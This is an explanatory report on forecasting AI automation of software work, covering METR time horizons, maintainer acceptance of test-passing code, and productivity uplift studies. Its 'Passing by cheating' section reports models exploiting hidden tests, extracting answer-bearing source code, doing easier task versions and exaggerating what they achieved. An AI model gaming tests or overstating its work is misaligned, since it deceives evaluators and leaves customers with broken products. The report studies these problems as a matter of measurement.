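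*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a larger gap when it compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI's use in their own work. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style figures from the models' scores on a capabilities index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. He notes that some may also come from tasks that nobody could have completed as given.

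A fixed 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about five doublings, or 22 months at one doubling every 4.3 months, but it would not change the growth rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies. If that continues, the trend on test tasks will be little help in predicting when AI will finish month-long projects in a real company.

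The 2025 study by Kwa and colleagues suggests the opposite. They rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the less messy ones. This evidence covers a much longer period than Naam's four months, but his concerns actual work. The internal figures deserve more weight as they accumulate, since they measure what the projection is supposed to predict.

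### What a 50% success rate leaves out

A company can use an agent that fails half the time if the results are easy to check. Work that nobody checks requires a much higher success rate, and agents reach that rate only on much shorter tasks.

Toby Ord has proposed a simple model of how much shorter. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Success then decays with length the way a radioactive substance does, and the 50% horizon h is its half-life:

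p = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would succeed on 25% of 32-hour tasks, 80% of tasks that take about 5 hours, and 99% of 14-minute tasks. For every agent, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. The horizons at all success rates would therefore have the same doubling time.

Measured 80% horizons are shorter than the model predicts. The GPT-5 figures are METR's original ones, as given by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

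| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate is constant | 80% horizon as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 3 h 51 min | About 70 min |

Some of the difference is a side effect of the curve METR fits. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the curve. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rose to more than 2 hours. Noise in the human times also flattens the curve. METR also tried a survival curve, which lets the failure rate change as a task goes on. With a correction for noise, the survival curve gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 6 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 14 minutes. A constant failure rate would put the 80% horizon at about 2 hours 12 minutes, so a gap remains.

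The rest probably comes from differences between tasks of the same length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the remainder. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across all 26 systems. In 83% of cases, an AI's attempts at a given task all had the same outcome, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if attempts were independent. Ord's model may still describe what happens within a single task, but combining tasks that an agent nearly always passes with tasks it nearly always fails produces a flatter curve than any one of them would.

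A company can gain only so much by retrying failed tasks. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. With retries, GPT-5 would still have succeeded on only about two-thirds of tasks around its time horizon, because it failed the remaining tasks on every attempt.

Nobody has measured 99% horizons, and the two models give very different estimates. For Opus 4.6, Ord's model gives 10 minutes, while METR's fitted curve, taken literally, gives about 20 seconds. METR doesn't report the figure, partly because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could make the result unreliable. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at about the same rate as those at lower reliability, since the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar.

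### Whether growth will speed up or slow down

An engineer who can run a six-month project can usually run a twelve-month one, because both depend on the same habits of planning, checking and correcting. One argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that if AI acquires those habits, later doublings should be easier than earlier ones, and at some level of ability the horizon would have no limit. In Ord's model, the horizon is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so an agent that learned to notice and repair nearly all its mistakes would also have a very long horizon. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth up to 2025 to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes.

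The record supports a speed-up, though not necessarily a continuing one. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time for task length at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. On METR's revised tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, but the figure reported in November was longer, at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. These figures come from different task sets and are only roughly comparable, but they fit a single change of pace around 2024 at least as well as a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

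Curves that rise towards infinity at a fixed date have matched the data poorly so far. METR tested one on the models released up to March 2025, and a plain exponential fitted much better. The accelerating curve in *AI 2027* reached an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025, but Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes.

The main argument for a slowdown, made by Kokotajlo, is that companies can't keep increasing the share of their computing power they devote to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which suit this kind of training. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test in which models work without external tools, but had too little earlier data on that test to be sure. In training, an attempt at a month-long task also uses far more computing power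 than an attempt at a one-hour task, and may still yield only a single pass or fail.

METR sees no sign of a slowdown in its data, but this is weaker evidence of continued exponential growth than it sounds. A curve that will eventually level off looks exponential early on, and tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of its ceiling.

Projections for longer tasks depend more on whether the doubling time stays constant. From a starting task length of 16 hours, a constant doubling time of 4.3 months leads to work-month tasks after 14.5 months and work-year tasks after 30. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, these times fall to 13 and 22 months. If each takes 10% more, they rise to 16 and 41 months. On any of these assumptions, it is reasonable to forecast month-long tasks, at 50% success on work like METR's, some time between 2027 and early 2028. The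 forecasts for year-long tasks differ by up to about a year and a half.

Forecasts of when an automated coder (AC) will arrive can depend on projecting task length far beyond what current models achieve. Kokotajlo's April forecast requires a task length of one year at 80% reliability, almost 11 doublings from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes. At a constant doubling time of 4 months, his estimate, reaching that length would take until September 2029, more than a year after his median. His median therefore relies on growth speeding up.

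## Whether code that passes tests is good enough to use

METR and most coding benchmarks count a task as done when the result passes automatic checks. An engineering team also needs code that someone is willing to merge into the product and maintain for years. If a lot of passing code isn't good enough to use, forecasts that extend benchmark trends will predict the automation of software development too early.

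### How a benchmark marks an answer

SWE-bench tests models on bugs that programmers have already fixed. The model writes its own fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. Some of these tests failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they check whether the bug is gone. The others passed both before and after, so they check whether the model's change has broken something else. The model gets credit only if its change passes every test.

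The best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 issues from 12 projects. People screened them to remove tests that would reject a valid fix.

Suppose the tests for the broken export button check that it produces a spreadsheet with the right columns. An agent could pass them by copying an existing function instead of calling it, so whoever next renames a column has to find and edit both copies. The new code might load every record into memory at once, which works for ten test customers but crashes for a million. It might also let a user download another company's customer list by changing a number in the web address, and the tests would miss this unless somebody had thought to check for it. AI Beat (2026) adds that an agent can pass the tests and still have changed files it had no reason to touch, or have written new tests too weak to catch the bug if it returns.

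Better tests would catch the security hole and the crash, but somebody has to read the code to judge whether a colleague will understand it next year and whether it fits the way the rest of the project works.

### What maintainers thought of code that had passed

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The changes covered 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Five models wrote them, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

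Nearly all the changes had passed the automatic grader. METR included 31 that had failed, to see whether the grader was rejecting good code, and found this on only 1 of 27 issues. The maintainers said whether they would accept each change or ask for revisions, and why, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. METR told them to overlook missing tests, which made the standard easier for the AI to meet.

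Maintainers can also reject good code as a matter of taste. To allow for this, METR had them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

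The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the human fixes had usually been reviewed and revised before the projects merged them, while the models had one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. METR also tried counting any change that a maintainer considered at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human fixes met this looser standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half of what the grader gave them, so pickiness about the last details doesn't explain the result.

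The maintainers chose among three main reasons for rejection: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the reported problem. Telling the agent about the project's standards might fix poor code quality. The Decoder emphasised that many rejected changes had functional errors, which are more serious because they mean the tests missed a bug.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting code also changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing code didn't solve the problem. They accepted Claude Opus 4's code barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but on many issues where the older model had failed the tests, they now complained only about quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models. The acceptance rate can therefore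 stay level for a while even as the code gets closer to being usable.

These results cover small repairs by models that are now more than a year old. The human fixes in the sample changed about 17 lines on average.

### Passing by cheating

On longer tasks, some agents pass tests by cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. While evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found that the model had hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

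According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the agent had cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than 8 hours. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a summary of METR's findings, gives the same figure. It adds that on tasks where progress is hard to measure, agents talked themselves into doing an easier version of the task and exaggerated what they had achieved.

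The true figure could be higher because METR can count only the cheating it finds. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), staff flagged runs with suspiciously high scores and had a second model read the outputs and report anything that looked like cheating. Both methods raised many false alarms, so staff read the flagged runs themselves.

Undetected cheating can badly distort a forecast. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was at least 23 times as long when cheating counted as success. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR concluded from Sol's results on other benchmarks that it was not significantly ahead of the best existing models. The longer estimate therefore mostly measured skill at cheating.

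Reinforcement learning can encourage this behaviour, because the grading program awards 1 for any pass, however the agent achieved it. Customers could have the same problem if they accept code because it passes a test suite. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the risk with two sets of tests. The agent can see the first set, which checks each feature separately, but not the second, which combines the features as a real user would. For the export button, the visible tests might check that users can filter customers by date and that they can export a list, while a hidden test checks that they can export a filtered list. Code written only to satisfy the visible tests would probably fail the hidden one. An agent making an honest attempt could fail it too, since features that work separately often don't work together. In both cases, the customer has a broken product that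 passed the visible tests.

### Saturated benchmarks and their replacements

SWE-bench Verified is no longer very useful for measuring the best models. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Three Sources, Three Different SWE-Bench Pro Leaders* reports that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 95% in an independent test. According to Baker's *Passing tests are not enough* (2026), OpenAI had already argued in February that contamination and badly designed tests limited the benchmark's usefulness. A benchmark is contaminated when its answers are in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially exposed to this because its bugs and their fixes come from public projects.

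Anthropic reported that Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, but it used its own supporting software, and Tech Jacks Solutions found that three other sources gave a more complicated picture. The change log for Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows how much this software can matter. In February, Epoch AI upgraded its supporting software and test environments and changed the limit on how much text a model could use. When it tested key models again, their scores rose significantly. A benchmark trend can therefore include improvements in how people run the test.

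Other new benchmarks are designed to measure usefulness directly. FrontierCode, published in June by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tests whether a maintainer would merge a code change. More than 20 open-source maintainers each spent over 40 hours building its tasks. For every task, the project's maintainer wrote a marking scheme that covers six aspects of the change, including whether it behaves correctly and whether it breaks existing features.

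GDPx is a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis with 206 tasks in 11 fields, including software engineering, chip design and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found a milder version of the same pattern in the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on Epoch's software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

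People who had early access to GPT-6 Astra were more enthusiastic. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, used more than 20 billion tokens on practical tasks and concluded that the model was one of a new class of fully capable AI engineers. Lee's result doesn't really contradict this, because Epoch AI's main index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so three points are about ten weeks of progress. Expert users can also choose suitable tasks and correct the model as it works, while on most benchmarks it gets one attempt.

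### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to measure how much of its own staff's work AI could take over. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research project design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received about as much background as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

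*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. Epoch AI would still have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The requirements that the models met may have been the easier ones, so the score doesn't mean that they could do 65% of the work.

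Some faults were hard to spot without understanding the work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their response length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's charts but still put so much information in its own chart that readers would struggle to follow it. The models did better on coding and data analysis, where the goal was clear.

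In a new round in November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

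AI models have rated their own output above better work by people. If they do the same with code, a company can't simply replace its human reviewers with another copy of the model that wrote the code.

Epoch AI is a small research organisation, and its staff both set the tasks and judged the answers, so these percentages won't apply to a bank or a software company. The contrast between clear and open-ended tasks probably will apply there, since METR found it too. The models that Kinniment and colleagues tested in November failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports.

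### Large projects and later maintenance

The largest jobs that agents have completed tend to be easy to check. The payments company Stripe used Claude Fable 5 to carry out a migration across a codebase of 50 million lines in one day, according to R&D World. Stripe said the model had compressed months of engineering into days. Anthropic supplied this testimonial as part of the model's launch, so it probably describes one of the best results.

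A migration changes how code is written or what it runs on, usually without changing what it does. The old version therefore shows what the new one should do, and existing tests can check much of the result. The work also often divides into thousands of similar edits, so it might count as many short tasks under METR's rule that a task must be one connected piece of work. A new product of the same size would be harder, because it would have no old version to compare against and an early design mistake could affect everything built later.

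A result after one day also can't show the problems that poor structure causes when people later change the code. If an agent has copied the export function into ten places, the first version works. But when the company adds a column, someone has to make ten edits, and missing one creates a bug. Maintainers who reject messy code today are predicting problems like this. Researchers could measure them by returning after six months and recording how much of the code the team has had to rewrite, how many failures it has caused and how long a new feature takes to add.

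Reviewers may be overestimating the problems caused by duplicated or bloated code if agents will also maintain it. An agent can find and edit ten copies of the same code in minutes, and later models might clean up what earlier ones wrote. METR notes that open-source projects may change their standards as agents write and review more of the code. But bloated code takes up more of an agent's context window, and agents can also miss a copy when making changes. Readability will matter as long as people have to work out why software failed.

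### Is the gap closing?

METR's maintainer study provides only weak evidence that the gap between automatic scores and acceptance by maintainers is widening. Acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the scores, but the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison was limited to models that were the best available at release. On scikit-learn's issues, the gap narrowed. The comparison will also be less useful from now on, because a score of 95% has almost no room to rise.

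More recent results suggest that the amount of usable work AI produces is rising quickly from a low starting point. When Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own tasks in February, AI failed all of them. By October, Epoch AI had dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. The best average score on the test then rose from 65% to 82% in a month, though the two rounds may not be strictly comparable. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test on real freelance projects, many of them in design, video and other fields outside software. The share of projects on which AI's work was at least as good as a paid professional's rose from 2.5% to about 16% by July.

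GPT-6.2 Astra trailed Fable 5.2 by 17 points on Epoch AI's work despite a similar benchmark score. This is a reason for caution, because usefulness may not rise at the same rate as a capabilities index.

METR's success curve can show how much a forecast changes if some of the code that passes tests isn't usable. If people can use a fixed share u of the work that passes, whatever the length of the task, an agent produces usable work half the time on tasks where its pass rate is 0.5/u. The table applies this to Claude Opus 4.6, which has a time horizon of 12 hours, and assumes that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every 4.3 months.

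| Share of passing work that is usable | Task length at which half of attempts are usable | Delay to forecast dates |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 hours | None |
| 90% | About 8 hours | 2 months |
| 80% | About 5 hours | 5 months |
| 67% | About 2 hours | 11 months |
| 50% | None | No date |

In METR's study, roughly half of the work that passed tests was usable. At that rate, even an agent that passed every test would produce usable work only about half the time. In practice, a company would send the rejected work back with comments, which would raise the usable share but take up a reviewer's time.

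If the share stays constant, every forecast date becomes later by the same amount and the growth rate doesn't change. If it rises, usable task length grows faster than METR's trend. For example, if the share rose from 67% to 90% over one year, usable task length would double about every two and a half months. If the share falls as tasks get longer, perhaps because long projects leave more room for bad design and cheating, the delay will keep growing.

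The gap is especially important for the Automated Coder (AC) milestone, since a company that needs engineers to catch bad code can't replace them all. But forecasts of AC need different amounts of correction. Kokotajlo's April forecast already required an agent to handle year-long tasks at 80% reliability. To the extent that he set the bar that high to allow for messy real work, adding a further delay would count the gap twice. Forecasts based on uplift need even less correction if the measured speed-up includes the time engineers spend checking and repairing the agent's code.

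## How much faster engineers work with AI

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. To measure it, researchers have to compare what people do with AI to what they would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Estimates from the past year range from 1.04x, in a randomised trial of open-source developers, to about 12x, in reports from Anthropic's staff. AI may well help the staff of an AI company more than it helps other developers, but much of the gap exists because the estimates measure different things.

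### The same tasks or equally valuable work

Suppose an engineer used to spend five days a week on the product. AI makes that work 1.5 times as fast, so the engineer now does six days' worth in four days. On the fifth day, an agent builds a dashboard showing who uses the export button, which would have taken 20 days by hand. The week's output would have taken 26 days without AI, an uplift of 5.2x. But nobody would have spent 20 days on that dashboard without AI. If it is worth as much as two days of ordinary work, the week produced eight days' worth of value in five days, an uplift of 1.6x.

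In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt says the quantity that matters for forecasts is "serial labor acceleration", which is how much faster everyone in a company would have to work without AI for the company to be as well off as it is with AI. This differs from how many extra people the company would need, because quadrupling the staff is much less useful than having the same staff work four times as fast.

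People report larger gains from AI when asked about their speed than when asked about the value of their work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders between February and April. Their median estimate was 3x for speed but between 1.4x and 2x for value, which METR asked about in three different ways.

Estimates of how long AI-assisted work would have taken by hand can overstate how much AI speeds engineers up, because they would have built less without it. METR (2026) used transcripts of coding sessions to estimate time savings for seven of its technical staff. It got factors between 1.5x and 13x on the tasks they did with Claude Code, which it treats as a soft upper limit on uplift. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate the unassisted working time behind each change that 41 core contributors made to OpenAI's Codex. In the second quarter of 2026, an estimated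 8% of their working days yielded more than 24 hours' worth of work, up from 2% a year earlier. Nobody could do that much by hand in a day, so AI must be saving these engineers time if the estimates are roughly right, though the three models often disagreed by a factor of 2.5.

### METR's randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides who uses AI or on which tasks, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports substantial gains in early trials of coding assistants. In one trial, productivity rose 55.8% on a set task, writing a small web server. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, those using an assistant completed 26% more tasks.

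In METR's trial in early 2025, by contrast, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. The sixteen developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose the ones on which they could use AI. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

The METR study's result is about AI tools that are now old. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant wrote that the finding might hold for its time, but that it would be a mistake to still cite it three months later. The developer also kept some important or daunting tasks out of the trial for fear of having to do them without AI.

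*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the follow-up, in which that problem became much worse. The follow-up began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. The table converts METR's changes in task time into uplift, so a figure below 1x means AI slowed people down.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
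|---|---|---|---|
| 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x (0.72–0.98x) |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.2x (0.92–1.6x) |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x (0.92–1.2x) |

Both intervals in the follow-up include no effect. But METR (2026) thinks the true uplift was higher, because the developers who expected most from AI often refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to give up AI for half of their work.

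Some developers didn't finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, the measured average time without AI was too short. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken.

How much of the speed-up these problems hid is uncertain. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis, estimates an average speed-up of 6%, or 20% using values deliberately chosen to lean high. The reanalysis can't settle how much was hidden, because it has no data on the people and tasks that never entered the trial. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially and that this kind of trial no longer measures the effect reliably.

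METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6, from February, or Claude Fable 5, from June. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up over Opus 4.6.

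Everyone had the same task, so nobody could inflate the result by building dashboards. But the pilot used only one task, with an easily measured goal, which is the kind that suits AI best. It also had no group without AI, so any uplift from Opus 4.6 would come on top of the 1.8x.

### What happened to output in companies

Company records cover far more people than the trials and include ordinary work. Most studies of these records count merged pull requests, the proposed code changes that enter a product, which is a convenient but narrow measure. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026), a review of the field, counted 187 different measures of productivity or related concepts. A typical study used five of them.

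*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft from January to April 2026. Those who adopted Claude Code or a similar agent from GitHub merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. They already had an AI assistant in their code editors, so the 24% is the gain from using agents in addition to older AI tools.

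The largest gain comes from a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output of merged changes within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and reached 1.5x as the developer gained experience. Output per person across the whole company nearly doubled after ten months, but that figure also reflects any other changes there.

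Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain, and the additional changes were larger than before, so developers weren't just cutting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that the company later undid stayed flat. However, reviewers each handled about twice as many changes and increasingly approved them without comment. The gain was also barely visible in old code. He and his colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and developers chose when to start using them and how much.

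Better models don't necessarily raise these counts. A US government order cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days in June. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 of the model's users with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 throughout. Having Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by only 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Around other model releases in 2026, developers who switched to the new model merged 2.4% more changes a week than those who didn't (interval −4.9% to +10.2%).

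The merge rate had little room to rise, because more than 90% of these developers' changes were already being merged, nearly always by the person who wrote them. The weekly count is better evidence, and it rules out a large immediate jump in the number of changes. It would not show whether developers used the better model to make the same number of harder changes. A shift to harder changes could explain why a model that cut the time for METR's fixed task almost in half had so little visible effect on GitHub. Another possible explanation is that developers were already limited by something other than the model, such as deciding what to build next.

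### What Anthropic's staff report

Surveys of Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. In one, Anthropic found that employees used Claude in 60% of their work and felt 50% more productive. In the surveys that the AI Futures Project uses for its forecasts, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in the seven months to April 2026. Staff who tried an unreleased model that finished training in October reported an uplift of about 12x, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

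METR notes that the surveys for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, and that the one for Mythos Preview was a Slack poll of 130 people. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that a staff survey on the use of Opus 4.6 was too small, offered too few answer choices and framed its questions badly. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

Greenblatt complained that the public didn't know what question people had answered to produce the 4x figure or how long they had thought about it. His rough guess in Redwood Research's article was 1.55x for the company's work as a whole and 1.75x for research engineering. He believed well-informed Anthropic employees would also put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

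Seven people in METR's survey gave at least two estimates of 10x or more for the value of their work. METR could check the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value. METR's employees, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suggests that companies ask about value instead of speed, and prioritize surveying managers or productivity researchers over the people doing the work.

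The surveys may also overstate how fast uplift is growing. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff compare the time their current tasks take with the time the same tasks would take without AI. As AI improves, people do more of the work it does fastest, including tasks they would never have done before. An engineer who builds one dashboard a week this spring might build three a week by autumn, and the reported speed-up would rise much faster than the value of the work. Forecasts that extrapolate the growth in reported uplift would then predict milestones too early.

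Outsiders can't yet use Anthropic's records to check how much faster its engineers work with AI. METR saw confidential material for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's headline finding, which AP (2026) reported as a doubling of pace within a year, is about the company's overall progress, not its staff's productivity.

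### Why fast coding has a limited effect on the whole job

Amdahl's law can be written as a formula for uplift. If coding takes up a share c of the working time and AI makes it s times as fast, then for the whole job

uplift = 1 / ((1 − c) + c/s)

If coding is half the job, making it ten times faster reduces it to 5% of the job's original time. The other half takes as long as before, so the whole job takes 55% of its original time, an uplift of about 1.8x. If coding took no time, the uplift would be 2x.

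| Share of time spent coding | Coding 2x as fast | Coding 10x as fast | Coding instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2x | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| 50% | 1.3x | 1.8x | 2x |
| 70% | 1.5x | 2.7x | 3.3x |

Going from a tenfold speed-up of coding to instant coding adds little unless coding is most of the job. The remaining work can also grow. If checking the agent's code raises it from 50% to 60% of the old total time, a tenfold speed-up of coding makes the whole job only 1.5 times as fast. But AI can help with the remaining work, by drafting documents or searching old discussions, which raises the limit on the overall speed-up.

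Faster early work may not lead to more finished work, as a trial outside software shows. For Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), researchers randomly gave 400 social scientists access to Claude Code for two months. Six months after the trial began, this group had started 14% more data-based projects than a control group, but hadn't submitted or posted more papers. Some of the extra projects may still produce papers, since six months is a short time to finish one. The free access also changed behaviour only modestly, with 42% of the group using AI for analysis, compared with 35% of the control group.

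### What people do when code becomes cheap

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. If code becomes easy to produce, they can run experiments that used to be too much trouble, or build three versions of a feature and keep the best one.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used this idea to estimate uplift from how much code Anthropic's staff produce. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) starts from a standard economic formula in which research output depends on the amounts of code and of other work. If the other work stays constant and code output rises by a factor M, then

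uplift = M^c

where c is again the share of time that people spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and c = 0.5, uplift is √8, or 2.8x. That is above the 2x limit because the formula gives extra code some value even when the amount of other work stays the same.

The formula might overstate how useful extra code is, so Kwa also varied how easily code can substitute for other work. All three rows below correspond to an eightfold rise in code.

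| How well code substitutes for other work | Speed-up of coding per hour | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| Moderately (the simple formula) | 8x | 50% | 2.8x |
| Well | 4.8x | 83% | 2.9x |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, people move their time to that other work, so an eightfold rise requires coding to have become extremely fast. If it is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects nearly cancel out.

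By the same reasoning, the eightfold rise in code is an argument against the strict 2x limit. If extra code were useless without a matching amount of other work, then even with instant coding, people would spend all their time on the other half of the job and get twice as much of it done. They would then have reason to write only twice as much code, not eight times as much.

That step assumes people spend their time where it is most valuable, but engineers may write more code because agents make it fun or because the company counts it. Each line of code may also be worth less than before. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's engineers now write 1.83 times as many lines for the same work, the middle of that range, real code output has risen by 4.4x. In a version of the model where AI speeds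 up unimportant code more than important code, that increase gives an uplift of only 1.8–2.1x.

Kwa thinks low-value code is another plausible explanation. METR's staff have built web interfaces and diagrams that they would never have written by hand, and he guesses that such code is worth 5–20% as much as normal code. His colleague Nate Rush suggested that, after allowing for wordiness and low-value code, Anthropic might be producing only about 2.5 times as much real code. The simple formula converts that to a 1.6x speedup, close to Greenblatt's guess.

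Kwa replies that wordier code can't explain most of the recent growth in output. Code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, and AI probably already wrote most of the code by then. Output rose to 5.8 times the old level in early 2026 and 8 times by the spring, but he doubts that newer models write much longer code than the ones just before them. His central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5x from coding agents alone, and any help with other work would raise it further.

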